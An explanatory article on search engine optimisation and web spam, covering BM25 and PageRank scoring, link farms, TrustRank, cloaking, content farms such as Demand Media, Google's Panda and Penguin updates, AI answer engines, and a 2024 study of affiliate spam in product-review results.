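# Search engine optimisation as an attack on search quality, and whether AI ranking can contain it

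## How does a search engine rank pages, and what does optimisation change?

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing a page or site so that search engines rank it higher, by honest or deceptive means. A high rank brings visitors, who bring advertising income, sales or commissions. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) points out that a search may return thousands of links while users care only about the top five or ten. Google accepts no payment for a higher place in its ordinary results, so an owner who wants to move up has to change something the engine measures.

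Some optimisation helps readers, but some cheats them with web spam, which means pages or links made to gain rank they do not merit. People in the trade call making web spam "black-hat SEO". The practice is as old as commercial web search, but search companies have since added language models to rank pages and, more recently, to write the answer itself.

### From the web to a shortlist

Google divides its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving results. No central register of web pages exists, so programs called crawlers revisit pages they have already found and follow the links on them to new ones. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. Crawlers skip some pages they discover because the owner forbids crawling or the page requires a login. Many sites build their text with scripts that run in the visitor's browser, and Google's crawler runs those scripts too, because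 otherwise it might miss the text.

During indexing, Google analyses a page's text, title, images and image descriptions. It groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show. It also records facts about that page to use in ranking, such as its language, the country it serves and how easy it is to use. Google does not promise to index every page it processes. A page that is not indexed cannot be ranked, so much of honest SEO is technical work to get pages indexed.

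Keyword search relies on an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages that contain each word, and it also records how often the word appears on each page. The engine looks up the query's words and can ignore every page not listed under them. Even so, scoring all the matches carefully would take too long. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearly universal solution, which engineers call "retrieve-then-rerank". A fast, rather crude method picks several hundred or a few thousand candidates from a collection that may run to billions of pages, and a slower, more accurate model reorders only those.

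### Scoring by keywords

The standard method for the first stage is BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and how rare those words are. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), a paper on search by AI agents, still calls it the dominant function of its kind in modern search systems. In the version that Xu and colleagues give, the score of a page $D$ for a query $Q$ is

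$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over each word $t$ that occurs in both the query and the page. Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the page, $|D|$ is the page's length, and avgdl is the average length of a page in the collection. Engineers choose the values of $k_1$, which controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word levels off, and $b$, which controls how heavily the formula penalises long pages. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) report in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* that the theory gives no guidance on either value, but that a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and a $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well in many experiments.

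IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is the rarity weight:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and one that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of about 2.2.

Each repetition of a word raises a page's score, but by less than the one before. For a page of exactly average length, the length term drops out, and with $k_1$ set to 1.2, a word that occurs $f$ times contributes its rarity weight multiplied by $2.2f/(f+1.2)$. One occurrence contributes 1.0 times the weight, two contribute about 1.38, ten about 1.96, and a hundred about 2.17. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, however often the word is repeated.

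Robertson and Zaragoza derive this ceiling by assuming that a page either is or is not about the thing a word names, and that the word count is evidence for one or the other. After a few occurrences, the page is almost certainly about that thing, so further ones add little to the score. Older formulas raised the score in proportion to the count, so ten mentions added ten times as much as one. The ceiling therefore makes keyword stuffing (filling a page with likely query words to raise its match score) less effective, although cheating plays no part in the derivation.

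Repeating a word still raises a page's score. Going from one mention to ten adds 0.96 times the word's rarity weight, while a single mention of a second, equally rare query word adds 1.0 times that weight. A page owner who understands the formula will therefore include many likely query words before repeating any of them. Farooq describes spammers repeating a few terms to rank well for particular queries, and also adding large numbers of unrelated terms to a page to match many queries at once.

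The length discount only weakly limits this. If the page grows to twice the average length and $b$ is 0.75, ten mentions still get 1.82 times the weight instead of 1.96. Robertson and Zaragoza explain that the discount has to be gentle because some long pages are merely wordy while others cover more ground, and length alone does not distinguish them. Of the quantities in the formula, the page owner directly controls $f$ and $|D|$. A word's rarity depends on everyone else's pages, so a spammer cannot control it, as Farooq notes.

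### Scoring by meaning

Keyword scoring fails when a good page and a query share no words. In its advice to site owners, Google gives the example of one person searching for "charcuterie" and another for "cheese board". *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats dense retrieval as a response to this weakness.

A dense retriever is a neural model that turns queries and texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and returns the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Engineers typically train the model to place a question close to passages that answer it and far from unrelated ones. The model processes each page, or each passage of a page, separately and normally long before anyone types the query. It therefore cannot compare the page's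 words directly with the query's, and has to use the same vector for every later query.

That compression has drawbacks. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev (2026) reviews evidence that dense retrievers are sensitive to how a query is phrased, and that a single vector of limited size cannot represent every possible set of top results. Unlike a BM25 score, a dense retriever's score also cannot be split into a contribution from each word, so even the engineers who run the model cannot read off how much a tenth mention of a word changes it.

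Velev compared 33 retrievers on seven test collections. A dense model, NV-Embed-v2, did best on four of them but was slow to answer queries. SPLADE-v3, which keeps an inverted index and uses a neural model to predict each word's weight, did nearly as well and was much faster. Some form of word matching is therefore likely to stay in use. The collections cover ordinary web questions, specialist subjects and instruction following. They do not test manipulation, so a model's place in the comparison does not show how easily a page owner could manipulate its rankings.

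### Reordering the shortlist

A reranker is a slower, more accurate model that reorders the short list of retrieved texts. Earlier rerankers, as Xu and colleagues describe them, learn from human relevance judgements how to combine many measurements. These include the BM25 score, how close together the query's words appear on the page, the page's length, and the links to it from other pages.

The newer kind, the cross-encoder, is a language model that reads the query and one candidate text together. It can relate each word of the query to each word of the page, which gives it a better chance of distinguishing a page that answers the query from one that only shares its subject. But it has to run again for every candidate, so it can handle only the shortlist. The reranker cannot recover a page that the first stage missed, however good the page is, and a spam page must also get through both stages.

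The layout of the results page depends on the query. A search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local businesses, while "modern bicycle" will probably bring up pictures. According to Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide*, the headline of a result comes from sources such as the page's title and headings, and the short description below it usually comes from the page's own text. The site owner's words therefore advertise the page to searchers as well as giving the engine evidence for ranking it.

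### When a model writes the answer

*Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (Farivar, 2025) notes that retrieved text may go to a language model that writes a reply, instead of to a reader. An AI answer engine, such as Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT search, searches the web and has a language model write an answer with citations.

Google says its own version uses two techniques. In "query fan-out", the model generates several related searches from the user's question. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. In retrieval-augmented generation, Google uses its ordinary ranking systems and index to fetch pages, and the model writes its response using information from those pages and links to them.

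Relevance is thus decided in two steps. The ranking systems first select which pages reach the model. The model then receives the question and the retrieved text, and its output determines which statements appear in the answer and which pages get a link. The second step has no formula like BM25 that an outsider could look up. It depends on how the company trained and instructed the model, and on how page owners worded their passages.

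Website owners have responded with generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping content so that AI answer engines cite or recommend it. Google says that, for its own products, this is still SEO. According to Google, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in normal results before an AI feature can show it, and owners don't need to create special files for language models or split their text into small pieces. This is Google's account of its own products, and Google has an interest in discouraging owners from looking for tricks. The account also does not cover rival engines.

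### Usefulness and its signals

All of these methods estimate whether a page is useful rather than measure it directly. Robertson and Zaragoza's theory of BM25 treats relevance as a hidden property. A page is relevant if the user would like to be pointed to it, which the system cannot observe. The best it can do is order pages by how likely they are to be relevant, given the available data. Newer models use richer evidence to make the same kind of estimate.

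Much of the evidence that a search engine uses to rank web pages comes from people with a stake in the ranking. The theory behind BM25 assumes that an author first chooses a subject and then uses words that suit it, so the words indicate what the page is about. An owner who writes for the ranking chooses words for their effect on the score, which makes word counts poor evidence of the page's subject.

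Site owners have complete control over their words, titles, page structure and number of pages. They have partial control over links from other sites, which they can buy or trade, and none over the searcher's location. Another signal they controlled completely was the "keywords" tag, a list of search terms hidden in a page's code. Google ignores this tag, and Farooq attributes search engines' general neglect of such tags to spam. Google says that hundreds of factors now affect relevance, which limits what any single trick can achieve but leaves owners many signals to work on. Gaming returns after engines change their signals, and explaining why takes economic theory as much as engineering.

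### Where optimisation becomes spam

Helpful optimisation makes the signals more accurate. An owner gives a page a title that describes it, makes sure crawlers can fetch it, adds text descriptions to images, and uses the words readers would use. Google recommends all of this. Farooq calls it "white hat", the trade's term, and considers it good for the web as a whole.

Web spam makes the signals less accurate. Google defines spam as techniques used to deceive users or to manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Its examples include keyword stuffing, buying links to improve rankings, cloaking (showing one page to the crawler and another to the visitor), mass-producing pages that add nothing for readers, and "thin" affiliate pages. An affiliate page links to a shop that pays the page's owner a commission on resulting sales, and it is thin when the owner has simply copied the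 merchant's descriptions. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to its AI-generated responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes this as applying existing rules, not adding new ones.

Many practices fall between useful optimisation and spam. Google allows paid links if the page's code marks them so that they pass on no ranking credit, and it allows affiliate pages that contain original reviews or testing. It advises site owners against "commodity content", giving the example of an article called "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", but does not forbid it. Many such pages probably exist only because people search for the phrase in the title. They don't deceive anyone, but they add little to what is available elsewhere.

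The borders are hard to draw because many of the rules depend on a page's purpose. Google's policies condemn pages made "primarily" to manipulate rankings, but purpose is no easier to observe than usefulness. The policy on site reputation is an example. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, so an outside company can gain rank by placing its page on a respected site. Under Google's guidance, a coupon section that a newspaper edits jointly with a specialist firm will probably pass. An unsigned article on CBD oils, copied from an online marketplace and placed on a business publication's site, probably will not. Google's reviewers look at design, quality, authorship and duplication, and no single factor decides a case.

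Another question is who should draw the line, since publishers earn money from such partnerships and Google can cut off their traffic. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's rulebook for very large platforms, because the policy appeared to hit a practice among publishers that EUbusiness reports as "common and legitimate". *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, defends the demotions as protecting search quality, and gives the example of a reputable medical site that hosts a poor page promoting online casinos.

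Google gave way in part. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since 30 August 2026 Google has not applied these manual demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. There it may instead treat the disputed section as separate from its host and let it rank on its own merits. Google's staff can therefore still demote the casino page on the medical site for a searcher in New York, but not for one in Paris, where the page competes with other casino pages.

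## How did spammers and search engines answer each other from the 1990s to today?

A casino page on a medical site ranks well because of the medical site's reputation. Spammers began using other sites' reputations after search engines had made several easier methods less effective, the easiest of which was adding words to their own pages.

### From stuffed keywords to counted links

The web became commercial within a few years. The share of web servers with .com addresses rose from 1.5% in 1993 to more than 60% in 1997, according to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), in which Google's founders, Brin and Page, described their prototype. Most search engines then relied on matching words, and companies already specialised in manipulating them for profit. Spammers abused text that readers could not see. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina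 and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of invisible keywords to its home page so that people searching for unrelated things land there.

Keyword matching also failed when nobody cheated. Brin and Page saw a major engine answer the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult, because the engine treated a very short page with the query's words as a close match. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the first ten results for a search on its own name.

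Google's answer was to use evidence from other people's pages. A link works rather like an academic citation, in that someone else thought the page worth pointing to. PageRank, the formula that Brin and Page introduced, gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring ones do. In the version that Gyöngyi and colleagues use, with $c$ for the damping factor, the score of a page $p$ is

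$$r(p)=c\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-c)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

The sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$. Each divides its score equally among the $\omega(q)$ pages it links to. $N$ is the number of pages on the web, and engineers usually set $c$ to 0.85. Brin and Page explain the formula with an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. The score is the chance of finding the surfer on a given page. Since every score depends on other scores, the engine starts with guessed scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the order of pages settles.

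Google also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it pointed to, since other people often describe a page better than its owner does. Groups soon exploited this by agreeing on a phrase and using it to link to the same page. Farooq recounts the best-known "Google bomb", in which a search for "miserable failure" in 2006 returned pages associated with George W. Bush and Michael Moore. Although this was a political joke, a shop could use the same method.

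### The arithmetic of a link farm

The last term of the formula gives every page a score of $0.15/N$ just for existing. One such score is too small to matter, but pages are easy to create, and a spammer who owns many can pool their scores. A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of one target page.

Suppose that $k$ farm pages each link only to the target, and that the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Leave aside links from the rest of the web. Writing $t$ for the target's score and $b$ for the score of each farm page, the PageRank formula gives

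$$b=\frac{c\,t}{k}+\frac{1-c}{N},\qquad t=c\,k\,b+\frac{1-c}{N}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\frac{ck+1}{(1+c)\,N}$$

With 1,000 farm pages and $c$ at 0.85, the target's score is $851/(1.85N)$, or about $460/N$. That is roughly 3,000 times the $0.15/N$ score of a page that nobody links to.

The links from the target back to the farm pages raise the target's score considerably. Without them the target would score about $128/N$, because the score that reached it would go no further. With them, most of the score returns to the farm pages, which pass most of it back to the target. The whole farm has a total score of $1{,}001/N$, the same as 1,001 average pages, but nearly half of that is on the one page the spammer wants people to see.

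Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also show why spammers cooperate. If two spammers with 1,000 farm pages each make their targets link only to each other instead of back to the farms, both targets' scores rise from $460/N$ to $851/N$. Hosting and domain registration costs limit a farm's size, but within that limit the score grows almost in proportion to the number of pages.

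### Spreading trust from vetted pages

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, removes the free score. Human experts first examine a small number of sites and pick out the reputable ones. The calculation is then the same as for PageRank, except that the last term is shared equally among the vetted sites alone. Every other site starts from zero and can gain trust only through direct or indirect links from a vetted site. The trust shrinks by the damping factor at each step, and a site with many outgoing links passes little through each.

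Brin and Page noted in 1998 that giving the last term to a chosen group of pages could make the system "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead". TrustRank develops this idea by having experts choose the group. It relies on the observation that owners of good pages have little reason to link to bad ones.

For the link farm, the change removes the $(1-c)/N$ from both equations. If no vetted page belongs to the farm, and outside links bring the target an amount of trust $\lambda$, its score becomes

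$$t=\frac{c\,\lambda}{1-c^2}\approx 3.06\,\lambda$$

The target's score no longer depends on $k$, the number of farm pages. Exchanging links with one farm page still helps the target, which would otherwise score $0.85\,\lambda$, but the other 999 add nothing. A farm with no links from outside scores zero, whatever its size. The spammer now gains most from a link from a site that the engine trusts.

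Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. For the vetted set, they looked for sites whose links led to many others, examined 1,250 by hand, and kept 178 that were each controlled by an identifiable body, such as a university, government agency or company. To measure the result, they sorted all sites by PageRank, divided the list into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sites from each group.

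When sites were grouped by PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. When the sites were sorted by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups had virtually no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down seven groups on average.

The method was much less useful further down the list. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so they received zero trust whether they were good or bad. Keeping only the first ten groups would have produced a set of sites that was 86% good, but would have excluded 45% of the good sites in the sample. One of the researchers, who had learned from professional spam hunters, judged the sites himself, which could have biased the results. The test also used a stored copy of the web from a time when spammers were working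 against PageRank and had no reason yet to seek trust.

But spammers had ways to get links from other people's sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of software manuals that attract honest links and contain hidden links to spam. Spammers also posted links on unmoderated message boards. In 2005 Google and other search companies introduced the "nofollow" tag, which lets a site tell crawlers to give no credit for links its visitors post. This helped only on sites that used it, and spammers could still buy or trade links.

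### Penguin

In April 2012 Google launched a larger change against web spam, later known as Penguin. Google (2012) estimated that it would change the results of about 3.1% of English queries enough for an ordinary user to notice. The estimate was roughly 3% for German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% for Polish, one of the languages with heavier spam.

Google gave keyword stuffing as one example of its targets. Its other example was a page whose links had nothing to do with its text. The text had been "spun", meaning reworded from an existing article, in this case to the point of nonsense. Farooq explains that spammers first copied other people's articles whole, then began spinning them because search engines penalised duplicates.

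Google did not disclose the signals that Penguin used, to avoid helping people game them. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a technical report on search quality, describes the change as devaluing irrelevant and manipulative links, which made link farms and bought links less effective. However, site owners cannot stop other people from linking to them, so if bad links can lower a site's rank, a competitor can create them. Later in 2012, Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links they did not want counted.

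### Cloaking and second-hand domains

Penguin's judgments were based on the pages Google's crawler received, and cloaking gives the crawler a different page from the one people see. The site's server can check the address a request comes from, or the line in which the requesting program identifies its type. If either matches a known crawler, the server sends a page written to rank well. Everyone else gets the page the spammer wants people to see. Farooq notes that visitors then find no trace of the spam that brought them there.

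A search engine can check a page by fetching it a second time from an unfamiliar address, posing as an ordinary browser, and comparing the two versions. A difference proves little by itself, because honest sites also vary their pages, by country for example. Gyöngyi and colleagues report that search engines in 2004 typically employed specialists to find and remove spam pages, which was slow and expensive.

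Spammers can also take over a site that already has a good reputation. Some break into badly secured sites and add pages. Others legally buy a domain name after its owner lets it lapse. Links to the old site still point there, often for years, because few people recheck them. Farooq adds that some engines treated a domain's age as a good sign because spam sites do not usually last long. The buyer therefore gets the links, the domain's age and the old site's remaining visitors.

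In March 2024 Google made "expired domain abuse" a separate spam violation. One of its examples was casino content on a site that had once belonged to a primary school. Google still allowed people to buy an old domain for a new, honest purpose. TrustRank would have had trouble identifying the casino site as spam, because reputable sites had linked to the domain in good faith.

### Content farms

Content farms needed none of these tricks. They mass-produce cheap pages aimed at popular queries to earn advertising or commission income. The pages may be original, written by people and visible to everyone.

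The best-known was Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006 that owned the advice site eHow. According to its annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*, it picked subjects using software that analysed search queries and other data to estimate what people were looking for, whether advertisers would value the topic, and whether a page on it could be made cheaply enough. Editors checked the resulting titles, and freelancers claimed them from an online list.

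Demand Media's software estimated the advertising value of each title before anyone wrote the article. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* takes its name from the topic that a company executive called the most valuable. Advertisers paid $15 to $20 per click on that subject. The company had learned that titles containing "best" or "how to" did well, while "history of" reduced advertising income.

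The writers' share was small. In Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), a laid-off newspaper reporter described working for the company for a week. On most days writers could choose from about 270,000 titles, which typically paid $3 to $15 each. The reporter's first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and earned $15. No doctor had checked it, and the reporter thought it might be wrong. After that the reporter looked for easy subjects and did less research, finishing a piece on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes. The reporter earned $360 for forty hours' work.

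Other writers did better. One had published about 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour when she pushed herself, and the reporter found her articles concise and easy to understand. Some articles answered questions that no newspaper would have covered. The case against content farms is therefore about their incentives. A writer paid per article loses money by checking facts, and the company profits once the page ranks and someone clicks on an advertisement.

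CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* examined the finances Demand Media disclosed in 2010. The company then published over 5,700 articles and videos a day. Its content had earned $107.7 million in 2009, or about $54 for each of its roughly two million pieces, but the company as a whole lost $22 million that year. Google supplied 60% of eHow's traffic, and advertising deals with Google brought in 58% of Demand Media's content revenue in the first half of 2010. So Google was sending visitors to the content farm and also supplying many of the advertisements they saw there.

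### Panda

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change, later known as Panda, aimed at sites that added little value or copied from others. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change, which began in the United States, affected 11.8% of queries. Google's engineers soon explained that they had asked outside testers how much they trusted various sites, for instance whether they would give a site their credit card details. They then built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to reproduce those judgements across the web. Panda was therefore an early attempt to measure a site's quality rather than its popularity, which PageRank had measured.

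As evidence that Panda worked, Google compared the sites it affected with those users had blocked through a browser extension. Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. It did not use the blocking data, so the overlap is decent evidence that it hit sites people disliked. The 11.8% figure is less informative because it is the share of queries whose results noticeably changed, whether or not they improved.

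The first version of Panda missed eHow, the most famous content farm. Fortune's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update* (2011) cites data from Sistrix, a firm that tracks rankings, in which eHow's visibility score rose from 270 to 310 while competitors such as Mahalo fell. In April Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users, reached more small low-quality sites, and began in some cases to take into account which sites users had blocked. These additions affected about 2% of American queries. By August, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011), Panda covered most other languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries.

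Demand Media escaped Panda at first but soon lost traffic. Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011) reported that search referrals to the company fell by 20% and eHow's page views by 12%. The loss mattered because the company depended so heavily on Google, but the business survived. Panda did not make it unprofitable to choose topics from query data, and other publishers kept doing so.

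### Affiliate reviews and "helpful" content

Product reviews suited the same method. A site finds out which products people search for and publishes a page such as "the ten best air purifiers", with an affiliate link for each item. Testing ten air purifiers costs money and takes weeks, but summarising the manufacturers' descriptions and other buyers' comments takes an afternoon. Most readers cannot tell a tested review from a summary, and a site that has tested nothing can recommend whichever products pay it the most.

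In April 2021 Google introduced its product reviews update to favour reviews with in-depth research over ones that merely summarised a range of products. Later that year it advised reviewers to show evidence that they had used the product, such as their own photographs, and to link to more than one seller. In 2023 it widened the system to cover services, places and media. These changes made convincing fakes harder to produce, but the site's owner still supplies the text and images that serve as evidence of testing.

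Google's helpful content update of August 2022 applied to whole sites. It used a machine-learning model to identify content that seemed to exist mainly to attract search traffic, and a site with a lot of it could lose rank on all its pages, including the good ones. This threatened content farms' profits more directly than judging pages one at a time, because each weak page could now lower the rank of the others. It also made mistakes more harmful to honest owners. After another update in September 2023, many small independent publishers complained of heavy losses, and researchers have since tried to measure how these updates affected searchers. In March 2024 Google merged the system into its main ranking.

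### Rented sections and machine-written pages

By then language models could write the pages. Demand Media had needed thousands of freelancers, and even at $3 a piece, their fees limited which topics were worth covering. A model can write a passable article for a few cents, so a page can be profitable for almost any query with some advertising value. The text is also new and grammatical, so it passes checks for copied or badly reworded articles.

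In March 2024, Google replaced its rules on "automatically generated" content with a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers the mass production of unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings. The policy applies whether people or software write the pages, so it also covers old-fashioned content farms. Google can enforce it without determining who or what wrote a given page, which it could not reliably tell.

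Google's other new policy that month, enforced from May, covered rented sections of reputable sites, such as coupon pages that an outside firm runs under a newspaper's name. Gyöngyi and colleagues had built their vetted set on the assumption that the institution behind a site controlled what appeared there. Renting out a section breaks that assumption, even though the links to the newspaper remain as genuine as before. In November 2024 Google tightened the rule so that the host's involvement in producing such pages no longer automatically exempted them, which led to the European dispute.

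Google predicted that its March 2024 ranking and policy changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later reported a 45% reduction. It has not published how it measured this, so outsiders cannot check the figure or tell how much each change contributed.

### Machine learning in the ranking

The spam of the 2020s succeeded against an engine that already used machine learning throughout. Google added RankBrain to its ranking in 2015, which, according to *The enshittification of online search?*, helped it understand what people meant by complex or unfamiliar queries. In 2019 Google added BERT, a language model it had published in 2018 that interprets each word using the words around it. Google gave the example of a query about a Brazilian traveller to the United States who needs a visa. Earlier systems gave too little weight to the word "to" and returned pages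 for Americans visiting Brazil. Google said at the time that BERT would help with one in ten American searches in English.

RankBrain and BERT help search engines match pages to queries more accurately. This does not hurt content farms, because they start from a query and have a page written to fit it. A better model of meaning may even help them, since their pages no longer have to repeat the searcher's exact words.

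Google also used machine learning directly against spam, through a classifier called SpamBrain that has run since 2018. In December 2022, it began using SpamBrain to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass links to others. Google reported that SpamBrain caught nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. These counts can rise because detection improves or because there is more spam, and they exclude the sites SpamBrain missed. SpamBrain may well have prevented much worse results, but the 2024 policies were still necessary.

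The antitrust case *United States v. Google* showed how much the ranking also depends on searchers' behaviour. In his August 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta found that user data was a critical input at every stage of Google's search process. One system, Navboost, uses 13 months of records of what people clicked after each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it at the trial as essentially a big table of queries, pages and clicks. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified that RankBrain adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results because it was expensive to run. The neural models therefore reordered a list that links, words and clicks had already shaped.

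Page owners have less control over clicks than over words and links, because clicks come from searchers. People try to fake clicks with software or paid clickers, but this is harder to do in bulk than making farm pages. However, searchers decide whether to click based on a headline and description that are largely the page owner's own words. Their behaviour after the click is more informative, since someone who returns at once to the results was probably disappointed. But someone who reads a fake air purifier review to the end and buys the product also looks satisfied, and may never learn that the reviewer had not tested it.

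## Have search results measurably got worse?

Researchers looking for a decline in search results have studied product reviews most closely. They found many low-grade commercial pages near the top, and the amount of spam rose and fell as Google changed its ranking. Nobody has shown whether results as a whole have got worse, because the public evidence covers only a few kinds of query over short periods.

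### A year of searches for the best product

For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. Each query combined the word "best" with a product category, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected results on 24 August 2022, and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 until 19 September 2023, for a total of 6.6 million. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study in effect compares Google with Bing.

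The researchers also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25. It searches part of ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million of the web's most popular pages. They analysed 79 million English pages from the collection to see what the web looks like before any engine ranks it.

The researchers couldn't judge millions of pages by hand, so they relied mostly on features that a program can count. They treated a page as using affiliate marketing if at least one of its links matched the patterns of any of nine large affiliate networks. They treated it as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks", which was correct for 79% of a hand-checked sample of 200 pages. They also classified the most frequent sites by hand. "Review farms" mass-produce shallow product lists alongside some editorial content, while "spam" sites contain only lists that look machine-made.

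| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir (BM25) | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 pages, unranked | 2.35% | 7% | – |

Affiliate links were thus about twelve times as common in Google's results as in the underlying web collection. Much of that gap is harmless. Someone who searches for "best headphones" probably wants a review, and reviews often carry affiliate links, which can earn commission for honest testers too.

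The order of the results is more worrying, because pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average. They were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. For most of the year, the average number of affiliate links on Google's results fell by about 0.2 with each step down the list. The correlation between position and affiliate links was almost perfect, at −0.99, but it uses the average for each position, which hides the differences between individual pages. The researchers stress that the features they measured cannot predict where any one page will rank. The correlation also doesn't show that affiliate links raise a page's rank, since owners who earn commission have more reason to pay for SEO, which would produce the same pattern.

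### How the results changed during the year

Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether search engines were losing to spammers, beating them, or in a cycle where spam leaves the results and returns as each side adjusts. They judged the cycle most likely.

The researchers tracked change over time mainly by the number of affiliate links that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, this number dropped sharply after the updates of August and September 2022, and less after those of February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Most spam sites disappeared quickly, while review farms often vanished after an update and later returned. Some spam sites had started as apparently genuine review sites before switching to pages of copied Amazon listings.

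Bing's figure rose until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70% between February and August, but was still rather high at the end. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against affiliate spam or had only benefited when Google's updates caused some of the pages to disappear.

One measure got worse on every engine. The type-token ratio, the number of different words on a page divided by the total, fell steadily throughout the year. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that text quality may not have improved even where affiliate spam had declined. But the fall is weak evidence about quality, because longer texts naturally reuse more words, and a shift towards longer pages could also have lowered the ratio. Even a careful comparison of ten vacuum cleaners has to repeat "vacuum cleaner" many times.

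### The headlines and Google's reply

The public learned of the study in January 2024 through articles such as 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. The headline overstates their findings. The researchers wrote that Google's results had improved to some extent since the start of the study, as measured by affiliate spam, and that text quality had declined on all three engines.

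Google's public liaison for search pointed this out on social media, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. The liaison counted two spam sites among Google's 50 most common sites at the start of the study and one at the end, and added that the data stopped in September 2023, before several updates. A spokesperson told Fortune that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of other queries Google handles (Confino, 2024, *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*). The spokesperson also noted that Google had done better than its rivals.

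Google is right about the direction of change, but the evidence for an improvement is limited. A fall from two spam sites to one is small. The researchers also made only one collection before the updates of August and September 2022, which had the largest effect, so the high starting level comes from a single set of results. If they had started in October, they would probably have found a smaller improvement. Google's lead over Bing does not show whether Google is better than it used to be.

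Google's objection that the study is narrow is also fair. The researchers chose product reviews because they expected the conflict of interest between searchers and site owners to be strongest there. That conflict is much weaker when someone looks up a train timetable or a friend's employer. The study can show a serious problem with product review searches, but results for other searches may be better.

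The study's end date weakens it as evidence for either side. Lily Ray, an SEO executive, told Confino in January 2024 that Google's results were the worst she had seen in her 14-year career. She blamed changes Google made between May and November 2023 to show more forum posts and other user-written pages, which spammers then filled with links. She had no measurements to back this impression, but much of what she described happened after the researchers had stopped collecting data.

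People who say Google has got worse usually mean it was better five or ten years ago. Bevendorff and colleagues cannot test that because they have no data from before August 2022.

### Did keyword ranking do better?

ChatNoir returned fewer affiliate pages and fewer spam sites than the commercial engines, although its ranking method, BM25, does little more than match words. The study doesn't show that BM25 resists spam better than modern ranking, because ChatNoir differs from Google and Bing in several ways at once.

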